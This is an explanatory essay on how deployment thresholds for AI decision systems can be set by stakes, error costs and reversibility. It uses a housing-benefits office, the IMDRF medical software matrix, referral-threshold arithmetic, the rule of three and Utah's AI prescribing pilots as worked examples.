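# Setting deployment thresholds for AI by the stakes and reversibility of decisions

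## What a deployment threshold is and what a tier does

A deployment threshold is the set of reliability and human oversight requirements that an AI system must meet before an organisation may use it for a given decision. Legislators and regulators usually sort systems or uses into tiers and apply the same requirements to everything in a tier, rather than write a separate threshold for every system. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern, as do government rules in Canada and the United States and the much older rules for medical devices.

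### Two kinds of error in a benefits office

Suppose the managers of an office that pays housing support want software to decide claims. At present, an officer reads each form, checks income and rent, and approves or refuses the claim. The software would do this for most claims and pass the doubtful ones to an officer, a step known as referral.

The software makes a false positive when it acts but should not have, as when it approves a claim from someone with no right to the money. It makes a false negative when it fails to act but should have, as when it refuses someone who qualifies. These labels depend on what counts as the act, so an error rate means little until someone has named the act. If the office had bought software to pick out suspected fraud, the act would be stopping a payment, and a false positive would be stopping an honest family's payment.

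A wrong approval costs the office some money, which it may recover, but a wrong refusal can make a family lose its flat. The loss from one wrong decision is its error cost. Suppose that in 1,000 claims one program wrongly approves 30 people and wrongly refuses 1, while another wrongly approves 1 and wrongly refuses 30. Both make 31 mistakes, but hardly anyone would call them equally good. The office therefore has to state the error cost separately for each kind of error when it sets its required reliability, the highest error rate at which using the system is still justified.

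A threshold for this office might then allow no more than one wrong refusal per 1,000 claims in a trial on last year's files, and require an officer to read every refusal before the letter goes out. The officer provides human oversight, which means having the power and ability to notice the system's errors and to stop or overrule it.

The company that develops and sells the software is the provider, and the office that uses it is the deployer. An office that writes its own program is both. The amended text of the EU's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, applies its AI literacy duty to both providers and deployers. The provider knows how it built and tested the software, while the office knows who its claimants are and what happens to them after a refusal.

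### Stakes, risk and capability

Stakes are how much the people affected by a decision can gain or lose. Risk is stakes multiplied by likelihood. Say a wrong refusal costs a family €2,000 in arrears and fees. If the software wrongly refuses one claim in 100, the expected loss is €20 per claim; at one in 1,000, it is €2. The lower error rate cuts the risk tenfold but leaves the stakes unchanged, because a family that is wrongly refused still loses €2,000.

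Capability is what a system can do, such as read handwriting or apply housing law. Stakes depend on what the system is used for, so a crude spreadsheet formula that cuts off payments has higher stakes than a very capable model that only sorts the office's post. Greater capability may lower the error rate and with it the risk, but it may also lead managers to hand over decisions they used to keep, which raises the stakes.

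A rule can assign tiers by stakes, risk or capability. A tier based on stakes stays the same when the software improves, while one based on risk can fall, provided someone measures the error rate and others believe the measurement. A tier based on capability applies wherever the model is used, even for low-stakes work such as sorting mail.

### Four choices in any tiering scheme

The designer of a tiering scheme has to choose what to sort. In the benefits office, that could be the language model, the claims product built on it, each use of that product, or each action the software takes. Sorting by model puts everything the office does with a model in the same tier. Sorting by use separates deciding claims from drafting letters. Sorting by action could let the software approve claims freely but make it wait for an officer before stopping a payment. Finer sorting matches the tiers more closely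 to the harm, but it takes more work.

The designer then chooses the criterion, which may be stakes, risk, capability, how easily someone can undo the decision, or how the work is divided between person and machine, as in the levels of driving automation. The designer must also decide what follows from a tier, since a tier with no consequence is just a label. The consequence may be only a notice to claimants, or it may be a test by an outside body or a ban.

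Finally, somebody has to assign the tier. A legislator can list uses in a statute, or a regulator can assign tiers on application. Under self-classification, the provider or deployer assigns the tier itself. It usually knows the system best, but it also has to meet the requirements of a high tier.

### The medical software matrix

All four choices are easy to see in a compact scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. This includes a phone app that diagnoses skin lesions but not the code that runs a pacemaker. The scheme classifies software by combining how serious the patient's condition is with what role the software's output plays in the patient's care.

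A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A serious condition progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, and the user normally has time to catch a wrong recommendation. A non-serious condition develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

As for the output, it "treats or diagnoses" if it leads to action at once or soon. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by helping a doctor towards a diagnosis or by triage. It "informs clinical management" if it triggers no immediate or near-term action. The combinations give four categories, with IV the highest impact:

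| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Two of the forum's examples concern the same disease. One program calculates the fractal dimension of a skin lesion (a measure of how irregular its shape is), maps its growth patterns and identifies it as malignant or benign. A malignant lesion can kill, so the program belongs in the critical row, and because its output is a diagnosis, it falls in category IV. The other program takes pictures of the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a clinician uses to reach a diagnosis. It is also in the critical row, but because its output only aids the clinician's diagnosis, it belongs in the "drives" column and in category III.

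Software that covers several conditions takes the highest category among them. Software for lay people without specialist support moves from the serious row to the critical one. For example, IMDRF put a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition. The same program would move to category III if it were intended for patients without professional support.

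In terms of the four choices, the matrix sorts intended uses by the pair of factors, so identical code with two different statements of purpose can end up in two categories. The category follows from the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, which makes this a form of self-classification. The category has no legal consequences of its own, because the forum described the framework as "not a regulatory classification" and left the consequences to each jurisdiction. The matrix alone therefore sets no deployment threshold.

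EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by risk, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a device's class determines whether the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor, before selling it.

The forum called its matrix a risk categorisation, but the matrix sorts software by something closer to stakes. It doesn't include error rates, so a program that misjudges one lesion in ten gets the same category as one that misjudges one in a thousand. IMDRF's later guidance, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), partly explains why likelihood is hard to use. Risk management usually combines the probability of harm with its severity, but there is no broad agreement on how to estimate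 the probability that software fails. The guidance therefore suggests setting that probability to 1 and, where possible, estimating the rest of the risk from other factors. These are how bad the harm would be and how likely a failure is to reach the patient. IMDRF also recommends categorising software before counting any safeguards, so adding a warning screen would not lower the category.

### What has happened to the matrix since 2014

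Nothing has replaced it. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) still lists it among the group's published documents, and the 2025 guidance expressly supplements it, with a wider scope that includes software inside hardware devices. In April 2026 the forum issued a draft for makers of AI-enabled devices, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) followed in August. These plans let a manufacturer alter a product after approval, within limits agreed beforehand with the regulator.

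In a September status report (IMDRF, 2026), regulators in Australia, Brazil, China, the EU, Russia, Singapore and Switzerland reported following the matrix in full. Those in Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States reported following it in part, although the Canadian and US regulators chair the working group on medical software.

These are the members' own reports. The EU classifies software under Rule 11 of its Medical Devices Regulation. In the current text, which the Johner Institute quotes, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decision may cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule does not mention the distinctions in the matrix's columns. Taken literally, it would seem to put both lesion programs in class III,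 because a decision that misses a melanoma may cause death. The link to the matrix comes from EU guidance, which Sidley (2019) describes as interpreting the software rules in line with the forum's framework.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 that uses the forum's vocabulary. Software that drives clinical management in a critical situation would be in class IIb, so the program that takes pictures of lesions would drop a class, while the program that diagnoses them would stay in III. The proposed classes do not exactly match the forum's categories. The UK government's *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device* had earlier proposed converting categories I to IV into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, respectively. That conversion would put software that informs care in a serious situation in class I, but the Commission's text puts it in IIa.

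Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that Nada Alkhayat, a Commission official, said it is complicated to turn a matrix into legal words. In *Technical Regulatory Affairs*, the trade association COCIR objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation for anyone to predict a device's class. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament was to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

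### Why rules use tiers

Tiers are hard to word, but the main obstacle to examining each system on its merits instead is the number of systems. In medicine, for example, the European Commission cites an estimate of 2 million kinds of medical device on the world market, in more than 7,000 groups. At the end of 2025, the EU had 51 notified bodies to assess general medical devices. Even though tiers exempt the simplest products from outside assessment, a shortage of notified bodies caused bottlenecks, and the EU had to extend its transition deadlines.

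The same arithmetic applies on a small scale. Suppose the benefits office runs 60 programs and a full assessment takes 20 working days. Assessing them all takes 1,200 days. If the office uses a table to pick five programs for full assessment, the work takes 100 days, plus about an hour per program to read the table. To be worthwhile, the saving of roughly 1,100 days has to outweigh the harm from any programs placed in the wrong tier.

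Tiers based on purpose are also attractive because they are predictable. A manufacturer who can determine the tier from a statement of purpose knows the obligations before writing any code, and a competitor with the same purpose faces the same ones. Individual assessments are harder to predict because assessors differ. The Commission complains that device certification practices diverge across the EU and that manufacturers cannot predict the timelines.

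A tier does not reflect any fact that its criterion leaves out. Two benefits offices might use the same software, but in one town a claimant can have a wrong refusal corrected the same afternoon, while in the other the appeal takes nine months. A scheme that sorts by use puts both offices in one tier, though a wrong refusal does far more harm in the second town. Someone assessing each office separately would notice the difference. Tiers can also lead to requirements that are too strict. The Commission concedes that several of its device requirements are disproportionate to the actual risk, and warns that the burden may lead small manufacturers to withdraw products that patients need. In its 2025 guidance, IMDRF also questions whether completely rigid categories are always possible or beneficial, since the factors behind a device's risk depend on one another and carry unequal weight.

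Regulators often combine the two methods, using a product's tier to set how much individual assessment it gets. Under the Commission's proposal, a notified body checking class IIa or IIb devices would audit the manufacturer's quality management system and examine the technical documents of a representative device. It would examine those of other devices only if it had a justified reason.

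## The cost of errors and the reliability it calls for

If the managers of a benefits office can put a number on the harm each kind of mistake does, they can calculate how sure their software must be before it acts. Doctors and banks face the same calculation, and lawyers have argued about a version of it for centuries.

### When to act

Consider the program that decides housing claims, where acting means approving a claim. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong approval, C_FN the cost of a wrong refusal, and p the probability that the claimant qualifies, which is the probability that acting is correct. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

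If the program approves, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it refuses, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Approval is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrong approval costs the office €500 that it never gets back, while a wrong refusal still costs the family €2,000. The program should then approve any claimant whose chance of qualifying is above 500/2,500, or 20%, even if the claimant probably doesn't qualify. If the program is deciding whether to stop a payment, acting wrongly costs €2,000 and failing to act costs €500, so it needs to be 80% sure that the family doesn't qualify.

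Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, says the essence of cost-sensitive decision-making is that it can be right to act against the more likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank screens card purchases. Refusing an honest purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest purchase earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Because correct decisions also have values here, the cost of an error is the difference between the value of the right decision and the value of the wrong one. On these figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase if it is at least about 85% likely to be honest, but a $1,000 purchase only if it is at least about 96% likely to be.

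The cut-off rises because a bigger purchase increases the loss from fraud much faster than the cost of a refusal. If both costs rose in proportion, the cut-off would stay the same. For example, €50,000 and €200,000 give the same 20% as €500 and €2,000. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes this point against judges who demand stronger proof simply because more is at stake. A more serious charge makes both a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal worse.

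The same formula can set the penalty for wrong answers on a test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident a language model should be before it answers. A right answer gains one point, and a wrong answer loses one point if the required confidence is 50% or nine points if it is 90%.

### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The best-known ratio of errors in law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Courts avoid defining "reasonable doubt", but they readily endorse exact ratios of errors, as Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) observe.

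Blackstone, however, was comparing how many errors of each kind occur, while the formula compares how bad they are. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% cut-off can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty.

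Suppose 1,000 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 100 are each 20% likely. Juries that follow the rule convict the 1,000, of whom 50 are innocent, and acquit the 100, of whom 20 are guilty. That makes five wrongful convictions for every two wrongful acquittals, which is far from Blackstone's ratio. The rule still reduces the total harm. If a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 and a wrongful conviction as 10, the total is 50 × 10 + 20 = 520, compared with 970 if the juries had acquitted everybody.

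A deployment threshold that prescribes a ratio of errors would have the same problem. Kaplow imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and a court that upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Nobody pays the meter as a result, so every driver with a ticket deserves it, and the court has a perfect ratio of correct to incorrect findings of liability.

Kaplow also doubts that the formula suits courts. A lower standard of proof deters more wrongdoing, but it also scares people away from harmless conduct that resembles it. Kaplow thinks these effects should determine the standard, and that the probability of guilt in a single case is a poor guide to them. The formula works better for decisions about the future, such as medical treatment or licensing. An examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than of an ordinary motorist. Decisions on benefit claims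 are also mostly about the future, though an office known to approve at 20% would probably attract more doubtful claims and have to redo its calculation.

### When to refer a case

Referral gives the program a third option besides approving and refusing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the best rule for when to refer in pattern recognition, where machines sort inputs such as images into classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version in which an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of c. On a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between.

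In money, the program should refer a case when the expected cost of its own error is greater than the cost of the review. Its expected cost is (1 − confidence) × error cost, where confidence is the probability that its decision is right. With a perfect reviewer, the program should therefore refer every case in which

confidence < 1 − review cost / error cost

If an error costs €5,000 and a review costs €50, the office may leave a case to the program only if the program is at least 99% reliable, meaning the chance of error is at most 1%.

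Real reviewers make mistakes, so a referral costs the review plus the reviewer's own expected errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the corresponding rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements:

confidence < 1 − reviewer's error rate − review cost / error cost

A reviewer who errs 5% of the time lowers each line by five points:

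| Error cost | Review cost | Refer below (perfect reviewer) | Refer below (reviewer errs 5% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €50 | 99% | 94% |
| €200 | €50 | 75% | 70% |

The confidence threshold for referral falls when reviewers make mistakes, because each review then prevents less loss for the same money. If an error costs €5,000 and the program is 97% confident, the expected loss without review is €150. A perfect reviewer would remove that loss for €50, so referral would save €100. With a reviewer who is wrong in one case in twenty, the expected loss is €250, and the €50 fee brings the total to €300, twice the expected loss without review. The two options have the same expected cost at 94% confidence.

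The 5% has to be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the program refers, which are likely to be the hard ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that a reviewer's error rate can also change within a working day. A threshold based on a yearly average may therefore be wrong for part of the day.

Weak reviewers have the opposite effect if a rule fixes the overall reliability instead of minimising cost. *READY or Not* (2026) examines AI agents in businesses that must reach a set level of reliability across their own decisions and the reviewers'. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases under review by 23 percentage points. To make up for the reviewers' mistakes, the agents had to keep only the cases they were surest of, and in 311 of 496 set-ups they kept none. Anyone who writes a referral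 requirement therefore needs to decide whether it should limit cost or guarantee a level of reliability.

Either way, a program's confidence figures have to match how often it is right. If it reports 99% but is right only 95% of the time, and an error costs €5,000, then each case it keeps carries an expected loss of €250, when a perfect review would have cost €50. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models, including the now dated GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, chose between acting and referring. The models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, with a note on how accurate such a prediction usually is. The accuracy at which a model referred half its cases ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would refer most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right. When the researchers withheld the note and had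 the models estimate their own accuracy, the estimates were too high in 66% of the conditions.

The models did the arithmetic better when someone spelled it out. The researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a referral, which means it should decide a case itself only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With that information and more reasoning, it made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. A small model trained to write out the expected costs got practically every case right, but only about 84% without information on accuracy. Someone still has to prove the system's reliability by measuring how often it is right.

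### Why requirements should rise with stakes

If higher stakes raise both error costs by the same factor, the cut-off for acting stays the same, but the referral line moves because an officer's time costs the same whatever the claim is worth. As the cost of an error rises from €200 to €5,000, the referral line rises from 75% to 99%. The same reasoning applies to tests, audits and other safeguards whose price doesn't grow with the harm they prevent. The reasoning rests on three premises, each of which is open to challenge.

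*Errors have costs that someone can estimate.* Elkan notes that these can be measured in lost time or the severity of an illness instead of money. The estimates don't have to be exact. An office that can't tell whether an error costs €4,000 or €6,000 still gets a threshold between 98.8% and 99.2%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested 16 sets of assumed costs on a collection of IT support tickets. In 14 of them, a cost-based referral rule did better than both automating everything and referring everything.

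A bigger difficulty is deciding whose losses to include in the estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, measures the cost of an error as the business the company loses when customers leave because of it. This leaves out the harm to people who read abuse but stay with the service. The provider of a general-purpose model can't know how much harm an error will do in every use, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match test penalties to real harms for this reason. The deployer is usually better placed to make the estimate, but it needs to count the claimants' losses along with its own.

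*Safeguards take money and time.* At €50 a case, reviewing 1,000 claims costs €50,000, and the claimants have to wait. If review were free and instant, every AI decision should be reviewed, and there would be no need for tiers.

*Officers make mistakes too.* Suppose officers wrongly refuse 20 claimants in every 1,000 and the program wrongly refuses 10. If a regulator bars the program until it wrongly refuses only one in 1,000, officers keep deciding the claims, and ten more families per 1,000 claims lose €2,000 each than if the program decided them. But a lower error rate than the officers' doesn't justify leaving the program's refusals unchecked. If it refuses 100 of the 1,000 claims, an officer can read all the refusals for €5,000 and prevent up to €20,000 of loss.

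The comparison has to include what people do with the software's output. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags mistakes in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, alongside ordinary review. 24 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 27 would if they corrected all of them. The simulated flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so a mistake the reviewer fails to fix stays in the payment.

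If the premises hold, an office should keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost more than the loss it would prevent. Where errors cause larger losses, it will add more safeguards before reaching that point. Strictly speaking, requirements should rise with the ratio of error cost to safeguard cost, so a cheap safeguard can be worth having even in a low tier.

### Rights, averages and scale

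Many people will object that the argument puts a price on things that shouldn't have one. A family with a right to housing support never agreed to lose it so that the office could save officers' time. On this view, other people's savings cannot outweigh a right, so it is a mistake to set the cost of a wrongful refusal at €2,000 or any other figure.

Refusing to put a value on errors doesn't avoid the trade-off. A court can be certain of never convicting an innocent person only if it convicts nobody. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) argues for weighing an innocent person's risk of false conviction against the risk of becoming a victim of crime. Even so, Kaplow accepts one reason for strict standards that the simple formula leaves out. Governments can use prosecutions against their opponents, and a very high standard of proof makes that harder, even if more ordinary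 offenders go free. The objection is therefore strong enough to limit where the cost rule applies. A legislature can ban some automated decisions, or guarantee everyone a hearing whatever the error rate, and then use the costs of errors to decide how reliable the permitted systems must be.

Averages can obscure large differences between cases and between groups of people. An average error cost of €200 could come from 999 errors that cost €100 each and one that costs €100,100. If the reviewer were perfect, a threshold based on that average would send every case below 75% confidence to review, which is too strict for the ordinary cases and far too lax for the disastrous one. Similarly, a program that wrongly refuses 1% of claimants overall may wrongly refuse 0.5% of those who write the local language well and 5.5% of the tenth who don't.

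Where the office can recognise dangerous cases in advance, for instance because the claimant has an eviction date, it can set a separate confidence threshold for them. With the costs above, the thresholds would be 99.95% for the dangerous cases and 50% for the rest. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that a single threshold assumes the program's confidence is equally trustworthy for all kinds of case. Separate thresholds avoid that assumption but need more data. Lonkar proposes separate limits on the most damaging errors, such as a misread amount or a lost minus sign, so that a good overall score can't compensate for them. Neither method helps much with a catastrophe nobody has foreseen, because there is no group to separate out and no record to measure.

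The rule also applies to only one decision at a time, so it can miss small harms that add up. If a program makes 10 million decisions a year about late fees and wrongly charges €2 in 1% of them, people lose €200,000 a year. Reviewing a decision for €50 would cost more than the error, even if the program were certain to be wrong. But a €20,000 test that halved the error rate would save people €100,000 in the first year, although no single decision could justify its cost.

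The remedy is to make the same comparison for the whole system, counting the number of decisions as part of the stakes. A tiering scheme that considers only how badly one decision can hurt one person would put the late-fee program at the bottom. Multiplying the harm of one decision by the number of decisions can still underestimate the total, because copies of a program tend to make the same mistakes, while officers make different ones. An applicant whom one landlord wrongly turns down can try the next, but if every landlord in town uses the same screening program, the applicant may find nowhere to live. That harm is much greater than the sum of the individual refusals, so it needs its own estimate.

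### Automating only the favourable outcome

An office can also change the cost of errors by automating approvals and leaving refusals to people, as some Canadian immigration tools do. Suppose the housing program can approve claims but must send any it doesn't approve to an officer. If it fails to approve a family that qualifies, the result is a €50 review and some delay instead of a €2,000 loss. A wrong approval still costs €500.

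Now that the program can refer cases to a reliable officer, it should approve only applicants with more than a 90% chance of qualifying. Below that, the expected loss from a wrong approval exceeds the €50 cost of a review. When its only alternative was to refuse, it had to approve anyone with more than a 20% chance, because a wrong refusal did so much damage.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies the idea to fraud screening. The software needs separate permissions to approve and to block transactions automatically, each supported by recent audits. Across three sets of past transactions, the software could decide between 67% and 84% of cases by itself on average, but it qualified to block automatically in only one set. With wrong approvals limited to 0.1%, automation fell to zero in one set and to 3.4% in another.

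One-sided automation doesn't prevent all wrongful refusals, since officers can still make them. It can also be unfair without refusing anybody. If the program is less likely to approve some groups' valid claims, those families wait longer for their money. Approvals can do harm too, as when a lender approves a loan that the borrower can't repay. A wrong approval there may do more harm than a wrong refusal, so if the lender automated anything, it would have reason to automate refusals instead.

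## Showing that a system is reliable enough

If the managers of the benefits office set a limit of one wrong refusal per 1,000 claims, they need evidence that the program stays within it. A test can only show that the true error rate is unlikely to be above some figure, and showing this for a low figure takes a great many test cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose officers check n decisions and find no mistakes. If the program fails with probability p each time, independently of the other cases, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

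(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A program with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of making a mistake in the test. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, warning them not to read too much into small trials in which nobody was harmed.

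To show that it wrongly refuses at most one in 1,000 claims, the program must process 3,000 claims without a wrong refusal. If officers find one, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of claims tested, so the office needs roughly 4,700 claims. Even a good program can fail the 3,000-claim test. If it wrongly refuses only one claimant in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one wrong refusal during the test.

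### What breaks the rule

The 3,000 claims count as 3,000 trials only if their errors are independent. If the claims come from the tenants of 100 landlords, each with a standard lease, and the program misreads either all of a landlord's leases or none, the office has in effect run only 100 trials. Finding no errors would then put the upper bound on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.1%.

The test cases also have to resemble the claims the program will decide. Last year's files include nobody affected by this year's change in the rent rules, and a set of tidy, complete files leaves out applicants who send a blurred photo of a payslip. Even well-chosen test cases will resemble current claims less as rents, forms and claimants change. An update to the model can make the evidence out of date immediately, because the old version made the 3,000 clean decisions. The office can run the same claims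 through the new version, but if the developer used them to tune it, a clean result is weak evidence that it will handle new claims reliably.

Officers also miss mistakes. If they notice only half, a run of 3,000 cases with no detected mistakes puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.2%. The office also has to count every test run, including the failed ones. A program that fails in 3% of cases has only about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake. But if the provider may start a new run after each failed one, the program has about an even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts.

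### Tiers with numbers

The EU's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy of high-risk systems without giving a figure, but some older safety rules do have numbers. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems such as burner controls and emergency shutdowns. Engineers work out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk of an accident, then pick a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that run continuously or come into play often, each level has a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range:

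| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, so 1,000 copies could reach the SIL 3 figure in under three and a half years. The strictest targets would still take too long. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The usual target for an airliner's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about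 340 years with 1,000 copies, and engineers have to start again if they fix a fault.

Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly bugs turn up as engineers fix them, but at such low failure rates this also takes an impossible amount of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on the output. If two versions each failed in one case in 1,000 and their failures were independent, they would fail together in only one case in a million. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million cases in 1986, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers would have to do the testing they hoped to avoid to find out how much more often this happens at very low failure rates.

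Engineers get most of their confidence in a system from its design. They can measure how often hardware parts fail and calculate the failure rate of the whole device. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of development and checking that get stricter with each safety integrity level. Engineers also keep the critical part of a program small enough to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. They add a backup that works differently, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure whatever the computer does.

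It is hard to write a specification for recognising acne, but a simple program can restrict what a model is able to do about it. Many AI decisions also do much less harm than a plane crash, so the required failure rate is high enough to test. (Makers of self-driving cars are less lucky, and need enormous test mileages.)

### Utah's acne pilot

A provider can also gather the evidence while the system is in use, with close oversight at first and less as the record grows. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can work with the agency that regulates a field to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. US federal rules exempt some pilots from their safeguards, whereas Utah makes safeguards a condition of the exemption.

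In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions through an app to adults in Utah, without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes how the app photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates a severity score. It can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance, and patients with severe acne have to see a doctor.

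A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the middle stage as 500 patients, which could mean 600 in all, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic.

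If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. With 500, it would be 0.6%. Whether that is good enough depends on what an error costs. If the wrong cream costs a patient $200 in wasted money and irritated skin, and a physician's review costs $20, reviewing every prescription is worthwhile only when more than 10% are wrong. Thirty prescriptions without an error would make that unlikely, so the stages look cautious for ordinary mistakes.

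It takes many more cases to show that a severe mistake is rare enough. Suppose the app takes a skin cancer for a pimple, and the delay harms the patient by the equivalent of $100,000. A review that reliably caught this mistake would be worth $20 per patient if the app made it more than once in 5,000 patients. Showing that the app makes it less often than that would take 15,000 cases without the mistake, so 500 cases provide almost no evidence. Nolla's main protection against severe harm is the pilot's narrow scope. For example, the pilot excludes oral drugs, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. But a list of permitted treatments limits only what the app can prescribe, so the app could still miss a serious condition such as skin cancer.

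If every disagreement counts as an error, the app is unlikely to complete 100 prescriptions without one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. At exactly 96%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 prescriptions is under 2%. Four disagreements in 100 would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 9%. Many disagreements may be about judgement, such as how strong a cream to start with, so the state and the company need to agree beforehand on which ones count.

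The weekly sample is used for a different purpose, to detect whether the app gets worse. If each sample contained ten prescriptions and an update raised the error rate to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 60% chance of containing no errors, and the first five weeks' samples together would have an 8% chance.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the app's output. It leaves federal law in force. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that this raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

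### The earlier pilot with prescription renewals

The stakes are higher in a pilot that Utah started with Doctronic in January 2026. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. These exclude controlled substances but include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Wrongly renewing either drug can cause serious bleeding, and wrongly refusing to renew it can lead to a stroke.

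Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Clean runs of 250 and 1,000 would bound the average failure rate across all drugs at 1.2% and 0.3%. But if the 1,250 patients were spread evenly over the drugs, each drug would have fewer than seven, and even seven clean cases leave room for a failure rate of 35%.

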